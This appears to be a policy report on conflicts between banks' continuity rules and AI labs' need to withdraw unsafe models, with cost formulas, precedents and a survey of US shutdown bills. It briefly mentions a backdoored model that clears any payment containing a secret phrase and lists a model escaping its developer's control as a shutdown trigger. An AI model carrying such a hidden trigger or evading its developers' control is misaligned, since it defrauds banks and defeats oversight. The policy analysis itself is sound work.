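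The procedure can be slow. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. Under a recital to the Act (European Union, 2024), providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 law on market surveillance. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond, although authorities can act first in an emergency. Article 93 doesn't require the Commission to consult financial regulators or consider customers who depend on the model.

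The United States has used export controls to the same end, as it did in June. They take effect quickly, but they were not written to regulate model safety, and their application to hosted models is open to challenge.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives no official the power to order a model's withdrawal. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly. They would also have had to consider the disruption a shutdown could cause to critical infrastructure, a problem very close to the bank's. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

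New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, so New York's bank supervisors may be among the first to learn that a lab has found a serious problem with a model.

Labs have also made their own promises. In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic committed to replace a deployed model with a less capable one if it could not otherwise make the risks acceptable. A company can rewrite its own policy, and Anthropic has since revised that one. But SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer to break its published framework, so a promise to withdraw a model has some legal force while it remains there. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar effect, because its signatories promise to restrict,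 withdraw or recall a model where necessary if its systemic risks are unacceptable.

| Source of the duty or power | Can anyone order a withdrawal? | Penalty for disobeying |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, the European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| US export controls | In effect, by requiring a licence for foreign users | Civil and criminal penalties |
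| California's SB 53 | No | Up to $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones |
| UK power of direction | Yes, over designated suppliers | Public censure or a ban on services to financial firms |
| A lab's own safety framework | Only the lab | None, unless a law such as SB 53 enforces it |

The UK appears to have no general law that lets officials order a lab to withdraw a frontier model. The financial regulators' power of direction comes closest, but it applies only to companies that the Treasury has designated. Designation would therefore give officials a way to make a lab switch off a model as well as keep it running.

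### Which rule would win

A binding government order would almost always override a continuity duty. If the Commission required a lab to recall a model, the subsidiary could hardly insist on its transition period, since a court would not order the lab to break EU law. The subsidiary might still claim compensation if its contract allowed it.

Orders from two governments could also conflict. Suppose US officials told a lab to stop serving foreigners, and a UK regulator directed it to keep serving British banks for another week. UK law can shield the lab from claims for damages, but not from prosecution in the United States, and it sets no fine for disobeying the regulator. A US lab would follow the US order. A 1996 EU law forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran, but it doesn't cover export controls on AI models.

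The outcome is much less clear if a lab withdrew a model on its own judgement. The lab could argue that the AI Act obliged it to do so, because the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The subsidiary could reply that, under the contract required by DORA, the lab had to continue the service through the transition period. Neither regulation ranks above the other, and no court has decided the point. A judge might favour the AI Act because it protects the public, but might also find that a tighter filter would have been enough.

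The lab could seek an official decision to protect itself. Under Article 93, if a provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding, so the lab could offer to phase the model out. A UK regulator could also direct the lab to stop. Both options depend on officials acting within hours, and a lab that believed the danger was urgent would probably switch the model off first.

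The lab's own safety framework is the weakest basis for breaking a contract, because a bank can ignore the framework unless its contract refers to it.

### The cost of waiting

Whether a lab should withdraw a model immediately or after a transition period depends on a comparison of costs. Let r be the chance each day that the model causes serious harm, H the cost of that harm, and T the number of days in the transition period. Let G be the extra disruption to customers if they get no notice, and F the penalty the lab pays for leaving abruptly. It is better for the lab to withdraw the model now if

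r × T × H > G + F

The left side is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the cost of not waiting. In an invented example, the daily chance of harm is 0.1% and the harm would cost £2 billion, so each day of waiting costs £2 million on average and 30 days cost £60 million.

| Situation | Expected harm from waiting | G | F | Better for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks unprepared, no penalty | £60m | £40m | £0 | Withdraw now |
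| Banks unprepared, penalty | £60m | £40m | £30m | Wait |
| Banks have working exit plans, penalty | £60m | £10m | £30m | Withdraw now |

The penalty only moves money from the lab to somebody else, so it changes the lab's decision but not what is best for everyone together. Without F, the harm from waiting exceeds the disruption in every row, so in the second row the penalty makes the lab wait when it should not.

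The formula is an approximation. Over 30 days, a daily chance of 0.1% adds up to slightly less than 3%, so the £60 million is very nearly right. At 5% a day, multiplying by 30 days gives 150%, which makes sense only if the harm can happen more than once.

A bigger weakness is that nobody knows the daily chance, r. With unprepared banks and no penalty, the lab should withdraw immediately if r is above about 1 in 1,500, but it cannot tell in an afternoon whether r is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. If exit plans cut G to £10 million, the threshold falls to 1 in 6,000, and the lab can act on much weaker evidence.

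The lab can also choose a shorter notice period. Each extra day adds £2 million in risk, so it is worthwhile if it saves customers more than that. Two days might let banks call in staff and start their fallbacks, which could prevent most of the £40 million in disruption while adding £4 million in risk. The next 28 days would probably help much less.

### Too critical to withdraw

The strongest objection to designating labs is that it could make their models too critical to withdraw, much as some banks became too big to fail. A designated lab has to account to the regulators for every serious disruption, and its staff might come to see a withdrawal as a regulatory failure, which would raise F even if no regulator imposed a penalty. Banks might also take designation as official approval, build more services on the model and keep fewer people who could do the work by hand, which would raise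 G. After a few years the lab might be unable to switch the model off without causing a crisis, and the government might tell it to keep the model running.

The UK Government's account of the regime, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, gives some support to this worry. It describes how regulators will work with suppliers to address "risks to the continuity of critical services", but doesn't mention cases where a supplier ought to stop providing a service.

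The penalties don't support it, however. Neither the UK regulators nor the EU overseer can fine a supplier for an abrupt withdrawal, so a lab's F would consist mostly of lost business, possible restrictions and time spent answering questions. The largest fines are in the AI Act, and they are for keeping a model on the market after the Commission has asked the lab to stop. A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion could be fined about €1.1 billion under the AI Act, roughly six times the most it could pay for refusing to cooperate with a DORA overseer.

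Dependence also creates pressure even without continuity duties. OpenAI restored GPT-4o and Microsoft restored Nayara's services under customer pressure, and no financial regulator is known to have asked for either. If banks come to depend on a lab, G will grow whether or not the Treasury designates the lab.

An undesignated lab would face the same pressure with less information. The regulators expect a designated lab to ask banks which of its services they rely on most, and the lab could use the answers to make its first reasonable estimate of G. HM Treasury explains that it can consult other government departments and regulators about a designation, so before deciding it could ask the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, how likely the lab is to need to withdraw a model suddenly.

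The objection is therefore fairly weak against the UK rules as written, and stronger against DORA's transition clause, which already applies to labs even if they have not been designated. Much will depend on how supervisors treat safety withdrawals. If they treated every one as poor performance, designated labs would learn to avoid withdrawals, even if the published rules stayed the same. The UK regulators began overseeing their first suppliers only in July 2026, so it is too early to tell.

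### Whether exit plans make withdrawal easier

Supporters of designation can argue the opposite, that a lab could withdraw a model more easily if banks had good exit plans. The numbers above support this, since lower disruption reverses the effect of the penalty. The estimates for the bank's fraud system also support it, since a tested fallback cuts the time needed to switch from weeks to a few hours.

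But many exit plans would not help the bank if a model were withdrawn suddenly. A typical plan covers choosing a new supplier, signing a contract and moving data over several months, which would help after a planned retirement. International guidance on supplier risk, hosted by Better Regulation, describes exit strategies as "unlikely to be a feasible response to short-term severe disruption" and recommends business continuity measures instead.

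Article 28 of DORA requires exit plans and, separately, contingency measures that keep the business running. In the UK, the bank's 24-hour tolerance serves the same purpose as the contingency measures. These measures reduce G in a sudden withdrawal, and an exit plan helps only if it includes them.

Even a tested fallback could fail to reduce G as much as the bank expects, if it has the same flaw as the model or too many banks turn to it at once. The lab also can't see how well its customers have prepared, so it will withdraw the model too readily if it overestimates their readiness and wait too long if it underestimates it.

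Exit planning helps with banks that have rehearsed losing the model overnight, but public evidence that many have done so is lacking. Preparation can also differ between banks. A lab might be able to leave twenty well-prepared banks immediately and still hesitate because three others have no fallback.

### When the lab pays only part of the cost

A lab will rarely bear all of the harm its model does, or all of the disruption caused by withdrawing it. It therefore decides whether to withdraw the model based on only its share of the harm and disruption that matter to the public.

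The people a dangerous model harms often have no contract with the lab, and they would have to prove in court that the model caused their losses. Banks are customers, so they can claim under their contracts or move to a competitor. Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting would cause £60 million of harm and withdrawing the model would cause £40 million of disruption. If the lab would pay for 10% of the harm but 25% of the disruption, waiting would cost it £6 million and withdrawing would cost it £10 million. It would wait even with no penalty for withdrawing, although waiting would do more damage overall.

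If the lab paid 10% of both costs, it would make the right decision without a penalty, but a small penalty would reverse that decision. Waiting would cost it £6 million and withdrawing £4 million, so any F above £2 million would make it wait, compared with £20 million if it bore the full costs. Exit plans would also help less. If they cut G to £10 million, the lab's share would be £1 million, and a penalty above £5 million would still delay the withdrawal. A £30 million penalty would therefore keep the model running even if every bank were ready to lose it.

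Labs can also be too quick to withdraw. A lab might fear for its reputation if its model contributed to a disaster, while its contracts cap what it owes banks for disruption. Suppose the daily chance of harm is only 0.02%, so that waiting 30 days would cause £12 million of expected harm, while withdrawing immediately would cause £40 million of disruption. A lab that bore half of the harm and a tenth of the disruption would compare £6 million with £4 million and withdraw the model immediately when it should have given notice. The best argument for a modest penalty is that it would improve this decision, but regulators would have to set it without knowing whether a particular lab was too quick or too slow to withdraw.

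A UK direction to keep a model running could skew the lab's incentives further. If the immunity from damages applied, people harmed by the model during that time probably could not recover their losses from the lab. The lab would then have little to lose except its reputation, so it would have less reason to challenge the direction.

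## Rules that could protect both continuity and withdrawal

A lab that finds a dangerous flaw needs to switch its model off within hours, and a bank that sorts fraud alerts with that model needs another way to sort them by the next day. Rules can meet both needs if they let the lab act at once but require it to offer a substitute and justify the withdrawal afterwards. Medicines and aviation regulators already handle urgent withdrawals in a broadly similar way. Several US proposals would let the government block a dangerous model, but their sponsors have described almost no provisions for the customers who depend on it.

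### Two months' notice for medicines

The EU's 2001 directive on medicines for human use requires a company to tell the national regulator at least two months before it stops supplying a medicine, "other than in exceptional circumstances". It also makes the company responsible, within limits, for keeping pharmacies supplied. But if a medicine proves harmful, regulators can prohibit its supply immediately, despite this duty.

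DORA's transition clause has no such exception. The directive does let regulators exceptionally allow patients already taking a banned medicine to continue for a while, which is similar to a transition period. This makes sense when stopping suddenly would hurt them more than the side effects would. But the regulator decides whether to allow it, whereas a bank could claim DORA's transition period as a contractual right.

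Companies also withdraw medicines on their own judgement. On 30 September 2004 the US company Merck stopped selling its painkiller Vioxx worldwide, because a trial had found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The roughly two million people taking it had no notice, but pharmacies sold other painkillers and doctors knew how to prescribe them. A bank with a tested fallback model could similarly switch if its main model were withdrawn without notice.

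Since a 2012 amendment, a company that stops selling a medicine in the EU has had to declare whether safety was the reason. Lawmakers worried that a company might quietly drop a dangerous medicine in one country while it stayed on sale in others. An AI lab could similarly be tempted to present a safety withdrawal as an ordinary retirement. That would help it avoid awkward questions and perhaps lawsuits, but other labs whose models had the same flaw would not be warned.

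In 2023 the European Commission proposed lengthening the notice period to a year for permanent withdrawals and six months for temporary ones. Regulators could likewise ask labs for more than 60 days' notice of an ordinary retirement without slowing safety withdrawals.

Medicines are easier to withdraw than hosted models in one respect. Pharmacies and patients hold stock, so supply usually runs down over days or weeks, whereas a hosted model stops for everyone at once. A bank therefore needs a substitute in place before the model is withdrawn.

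### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines to change their flight manuals and allowed the planes to keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. In December 2018, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

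China grounded the plane the day after the second crash, and the EU and the UK followed a day later. On 12 March the FAA still saw no basis for grounding it, but it did so on the 13th. US law allows the FAA to issue emergency orders that take effect immediately, so airlines had no notice. Planes already in the air could finish their flights, and airlines could later fly empty ones to storage. The US grounding lasted 20 months.

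A rule for AI models could copy the allowance for planes in the air. An agent halfway through a batch of payments may do more damage by stopping immediately than by finishing its current payment, so a lab could refuse new jobs at once and give running ones a few more minutes.

Airlines stopped flying the Boeing 737 MAX without first finding replacements. They cancelled flights and kept older aircraft in service, and in July 2019 Boeing announced a $4.9 billion charge to compensate them. Boeing owed this money because of the defect, so it would have gained nothing by delaying the grounding. A lab could similarly be required to compensate banks whenever a model turned out to be unsafe, whether it withdrew the model today or in 30 days. The payment would then give the lab no reason to wait. But it might discourage the lab from looking for flaws, which is one argument for outside testing.

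The FAA knew the plane best but was among the last authorities to act, which also shows the risk of leaving the decision to the authority closest to the manufacturer.

### An exemption for safety withdrawals

The simplest change would be an explicit exemption that lets a supplier end a service without a transition period if it has reasonable grounds to believe the service is dangerous. In the UK, no rule forbids a withdrawal, so the regulators could do this by adding a paragraph to their guidance. They could also promise not to order a lab to keep a model running against the advice of a safety authority.

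In the EU, lawmakers would have to amend DORA, which could take years. Contracts offer a quicker route. DORA requires an "adequate" transition period, so a bank and a lab could agree that a period of zero is adequate for an unsafe version if the lab supplies another model. Under DORA, banks and suppliers must also consider standard clauses drawn up by public authorities, and the European authorities could publish one on this point. Courts might not accept a period of zero, but a signed clause would put the lab in a much better position than a contract that didn't address the issue.

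Labs would presumably welcome an exemption. Banks could fairly object that it would remove the lab's legal risk without solving the banks' own problem, and that a lab might use it to withdraw a model that had merely become expensive. An exemption is therefore worth having only in combination with some of the other measures.

### An older version as the fallback

Regulators could require a lab to keep an older model version ready as a fallback. The lab would name it in advance, let banks test their systems against it, and charge no more for it. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy already included the option of replacing a dangerous model with a less capable one, and Opus 4.8 served as the fallback for Fable 5's customers in June 2026.

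Capacity is less of a problem than it seems, because switching off a model frees the computers that ran it, and the lab can load the older version on to many of them. Another provider would not gain this spare capacity and might have to turn away some of the banks that switched to it at once. The lab would mainly have to pay for upkeep, including new filters for the old version and regular checks that it still works.

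However, an older version may not be safer. Attackers have had longer to study it, and its safeguards may be weaker. If someone tampered with training data that both versions share, both will have the resulting flaw. A lab should therefore be free to change its named fallback, and a bank should have another option in case the lab has no safe model to offer.

Banks could share a fallback. Hellum (2026), in *When the regulator moves faster than the law*, notes that the Bank of England's July stability report lists stand-in facilities for critical services among the measures the whole sector should consider. Hellum, who works for a compliance software company, describes this as one institution taking over another's basic functions during an incident. For AI, banks might jointly pay to run a model with downloadable weights on servers they control. No lab could withdraw it, but every bank that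 switched to it would be exposed to the same weaknesses.

### Withdrawing the riskiest uses first

A lab could also withdraw a model in stages, starting with the riskiest uses. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, also includes steps short of a shutdown. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown.

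The table uses invented figures. It divides the costs in the earlier example among three uses of one model. In that example, waiting 30 days cost £60 million in expected harm, and withdrawing the model immediately cost £40 million in disruption.

| Use of the model | Expected harm from waiting 30 days | Disruption from stopping now | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | £45m | £5m | Stop now |
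| Public chatbots | £12m | £10m | Stop now |
| Sorting alerts inside banks | £3m | £25m | Give 30 days' notice |

Choosing the cheaper option for each use costs £18 million in total, less than half the cost of stopping everything at once. The saving comes from the bank's use, where the model is useful and outsiders can't easily reach it.

The lab has to tell the uses apart, which is hard when it sees only requests and answers. A bank could help by giving its fraud system a separate account with the lab, which the lab would leave on during a shutdown. But customers would then be tempted to register everything as vital, and criminals would have a good reason to steal a bank's login details. Staging also fails if the flaw is in fraud handling itself, as with the model that clears any payment containing a secret phrase, because the bank's use would then have to stop first.

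Some restrictions could come from outside the lab. Hellum reports that Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor, has raised the idea of market-wide guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. An exchange could shut out faulty trading agents without disturbing a bank that uses the same model for fraud alerts.

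### Telling the regulators, and practising

A designated lab would already have to report a withdrawal to the UK regulators as soon as practicable. A new rule could extend this duty to undesignated labs that serve banks and require the report at the moment of withdrawal. The regulators could then warn banks that use the model through a vendor and ask other labs how much capacity they have. They could also tell supervisors to expect some banks to miss their tolerances.

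Under the US proposals, incident reports would go elsewhere, and some would arrive too late for a bank. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department, which is three times the fraud bank's tolerance. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

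If regulators are told in advance that a model will be withdrawn, more people will know, which makes it more likely that someone trades on the news or that criminals hurry to use the model while they can. Advance notice also gives officials time to ask the lab to wait. The lab should therefore notify regulators at the same time as it shuts the model down, and the notice should not require a reply.

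Drills would show whether these rules work, and a lab could run small ones of its own alongside the Bank of England's exercises. Some software companies switch off an old interface for an hour or so before removing it, so that customers who have forgotten about it notice in time. GitHub calls this a "brownout". A lab could do the same with a model version one Sunday morning a quarter. This would quickly expose vendors that secretly depended on the model, but it would also cause some real failures, and banks would probably insist on choosing the date. If only volunteers took part, the drill would mostly test banks that were already prepared.

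### Copies of the weights

Leaving a copy of the model's weights in escrow with an independent party would help banks if the lab went bankrupt, but not if the model itself were unsafe. Escrow is also riskier for weights than for ordinary software, because anyone who stole the copy could run a frontier model without filters, and nobody could switch it off. Banks would need suitable computers and people able to run the model, and US export controls might stop a UK bank from receiving the weights at all. It might still be worthwhile for the lab to deposit an older, less capable model under a contract that allows release only if the lab becomes insolvent. Even then, a bank that could run such a model could probably run one with downloadable weights instead and avoid the legal work.

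### Who should decide

Wrongly switching off a model is usually easier to fix than wrongly leaving it on. A lab can restore a model within minutes of learning that it is harmless, but it can't undo an attack that the model helped carry out. This is a good reason to let the lab act first on its own judgement and have an independent reviewer check the decision within a few days.

Financial regulators are poorly placed to do the checking, because they can judge how much a shutdown will disrupt banks but not whether a jailbreak gives attackers anything new. The EU's AI Office already has the power to demand access to a model. In the UK, the AI Security Institute has the expertise but would probably need legal powers to see a lab's evidence. Financial regulators could advise whichever body does the checking on timing, such as whether banks with no fallback should keep access for two more days.

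If the checker decided that the lab had no reasonable grounds, it could treat the shutdown as a retirement without proper notice, and the lab would owe whatever its contracts provide. It should not make the lab run the model again. Labs would then pay for careless or dishonest withdrawals but not for honest mistakes. An urgent decision would still carry some legal risk, but far less than if every abrupt shutdown counted as a breach.

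The June order against Fable 5 had no independent check of this kind. The government that ordered the shutdown also decided when to end it, and outside experts could judge only the evidence that Anthropic showed them.

### Safety as a cover for business decisions

A lab might have several business reasons to get rid of a model quickly. An old model takes up computers that could run a more profitable one, and some customers will pay for a dearer version only if the cheaper one disappears. Claiming a safety problem would let the lab skip the notice period. A few conditions would make this much less attractive:

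- The lab declares its grounds in writing on the day and gives the checker its evidence within, say, three days.
- For the length of the normal notice period, it offers a substitute at the old model's price or the substitute's price, whichever is lower.
- It stops using the model for its own products too, and keeps it available to selected customers only if the checker agrees.
- It does not sell the same model again until it can show what it has fixed.

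The price condition probably matters most, since it removes much of the profit from a false alarm without anyone having to prove what the lab's managers were thinking. The third condition needs its exception because a lab can have a good safety reason to restore access to known organisations first, as happened with Mythos 5.

These conditions would not catch everything. A lab could still save money by replacing an expensive model with a cheaper one, even at the lower price, and real safety problems will sometimes coincide with commercial ones. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update was bad for both users and the company's reputation, and it would be pointless to ask which concern led OpenAI to reverse it.

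### Duties on banks, critical infrastructure and a Finra for AI

Supervisors could get quite far without designating the labs, by putting duties on banks alone. On 7 July 2026 the ECB's supervisors asked the large banks they oversee for action plans against AI-driven cyber threats by 31 October, according to Hellum. They could ask in the same way for each bank's plan for losing its main AI model, and would have an answer from every large bank within four months. This would deal directly with the customers who depend on a model and cover every lab at once. But a bank can't make a lab reveal how it decides on withdrawals, and no single bank can see whether the others have all picked the same fallback.

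In the United States, SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would designate the AI sector, including frontier models, data centres and specialised hardware, as critical infrastructure and put the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of its cybersecurity. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026) explains that this would give the sector access to federal services, tools and resources.

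The proposal is mainly an offer of help against attackers, though its name sounds like the UK regime. Fewer successful attacks would mean fewer outages and less need to suspend a whole service after a break-in. But the proposal doesn't prepare banks for a deliberate shutdown. It might even make one harder politically, since officials who had just declared a service critical would be unhappy to see its owner turn it off.

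In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an AI watchdog modelled on Finra, the industry-funded body that regulates US brokers. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan and that the watchdog would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a similar idea that week, in which independent technical experts would review models and the industry would pay.

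Under the administration's plan, financial and technology companies would set safety standards together, so banks could ask for a standard on fallbacks, an advantage over the other US proposals. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone had planned one. But a large bank that relied on a model might not vote for a strict rule on withdrawing it.

### What Congress is considering

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government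 evaluators inside the labs and require models to meet government standards.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan has since revised, sets out the emergency power in the most detail. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, so together they could last 135 days before the Secretary had to make a fresh finding. The developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too urgent. It could also demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order.

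This procedure doesn't mention customers, but parts of it would incidentally help them. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, so a bank that saw the order could better estimate how long it would need its fallback. Giving the lab a chance to fix the problem would also give it some days to warn its customers.

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Help with cyber weapons counts only if it isn't otherwise publicly available. If Anthropic was right that other models could produce the same attack demonstration as Fable 5, the risk behind the June order would probably not have met this definition. The July bill also made this power the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic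 risk. The government could still have argued that its concern in June was China and export controls.

A model that cleared fraudulent payments would usually fall short of the threshold too, which would leave the decision to the lab. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the bill's four triggers for reporting an incident involve no harm, so officials would learn of many problems they had no power to act on.

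The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" in cases of serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), but their announcement mentions no arrangements for customers. Hashim and colleagues note that the power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In the meantime, the government could shut down a model before its own evaluators had started work, and banks would have no new reason to prepare for a shutdown. The sponsors are still asking for comments, so they could still add a clause on fallbacks.

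The MONITOR Act largely avoids the problem because the regulator can refuse to approve a model before release, when no bank has built anything on it. But if the regulator later found a fault in a model it had approved, banks would be as exposed as they were in June.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a separate Senate draft that combines a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI companies. A duty of care might cover how a company treats customers during a shutdown, but its obvious target is harm from the models themselves.

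Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that under Anthropic's own draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

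After what happened in June, Anthropic has an interest in a high threshold for shutdown orders. A high threshold would also suit banks because it would mean fewer sudden shutdowns, and a judge would be a better check on officials than the June procedure was. But it would not help a bank once an order came, and the accounts of the draft mention no help for customers.

Dario Amodei went further in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. These measures mostly apply before a model reaches customers, so they would cause banks little disruption. If they worked, labs would also have fewer dangerous models to withdraw later.

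| Proposal | Who could block a model | When | Customers who depend on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK designation | A financial regulator, by direction | When necessary or expedient for its objectives | Covered by testing, incident and termination rules |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | No provision, though orders have time limits |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator | Before release | Few, because the model is not yet on sale |
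| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger before release; serious and immediate danger | None described |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Possible catastrophic harm | None described, though a slowdown would disrupt less |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Imminent risk above a set threshold | None reported |
| Amodei's proposals | The government | Mainly during training | Hardly affected |
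| Finra-like watchdog | Undecided | Undecided | None described, but banks would help set standards |
| Critical infrastructure status | Nobody | Not applicable | Better protection from attacks only |

A country could combine the UK's protection for a supplier's customers with the tests in the American proposals for when a model is too dangerous to run, since neither approach does both. A UK bank may be subject to both sets of rules anyway, because most of the labs it buys from are American. The Commerce Department would have no duty to consider the effect on fraud alerts in London, so UK regulators would have to make sure beforehand that British banks could manage without the model.
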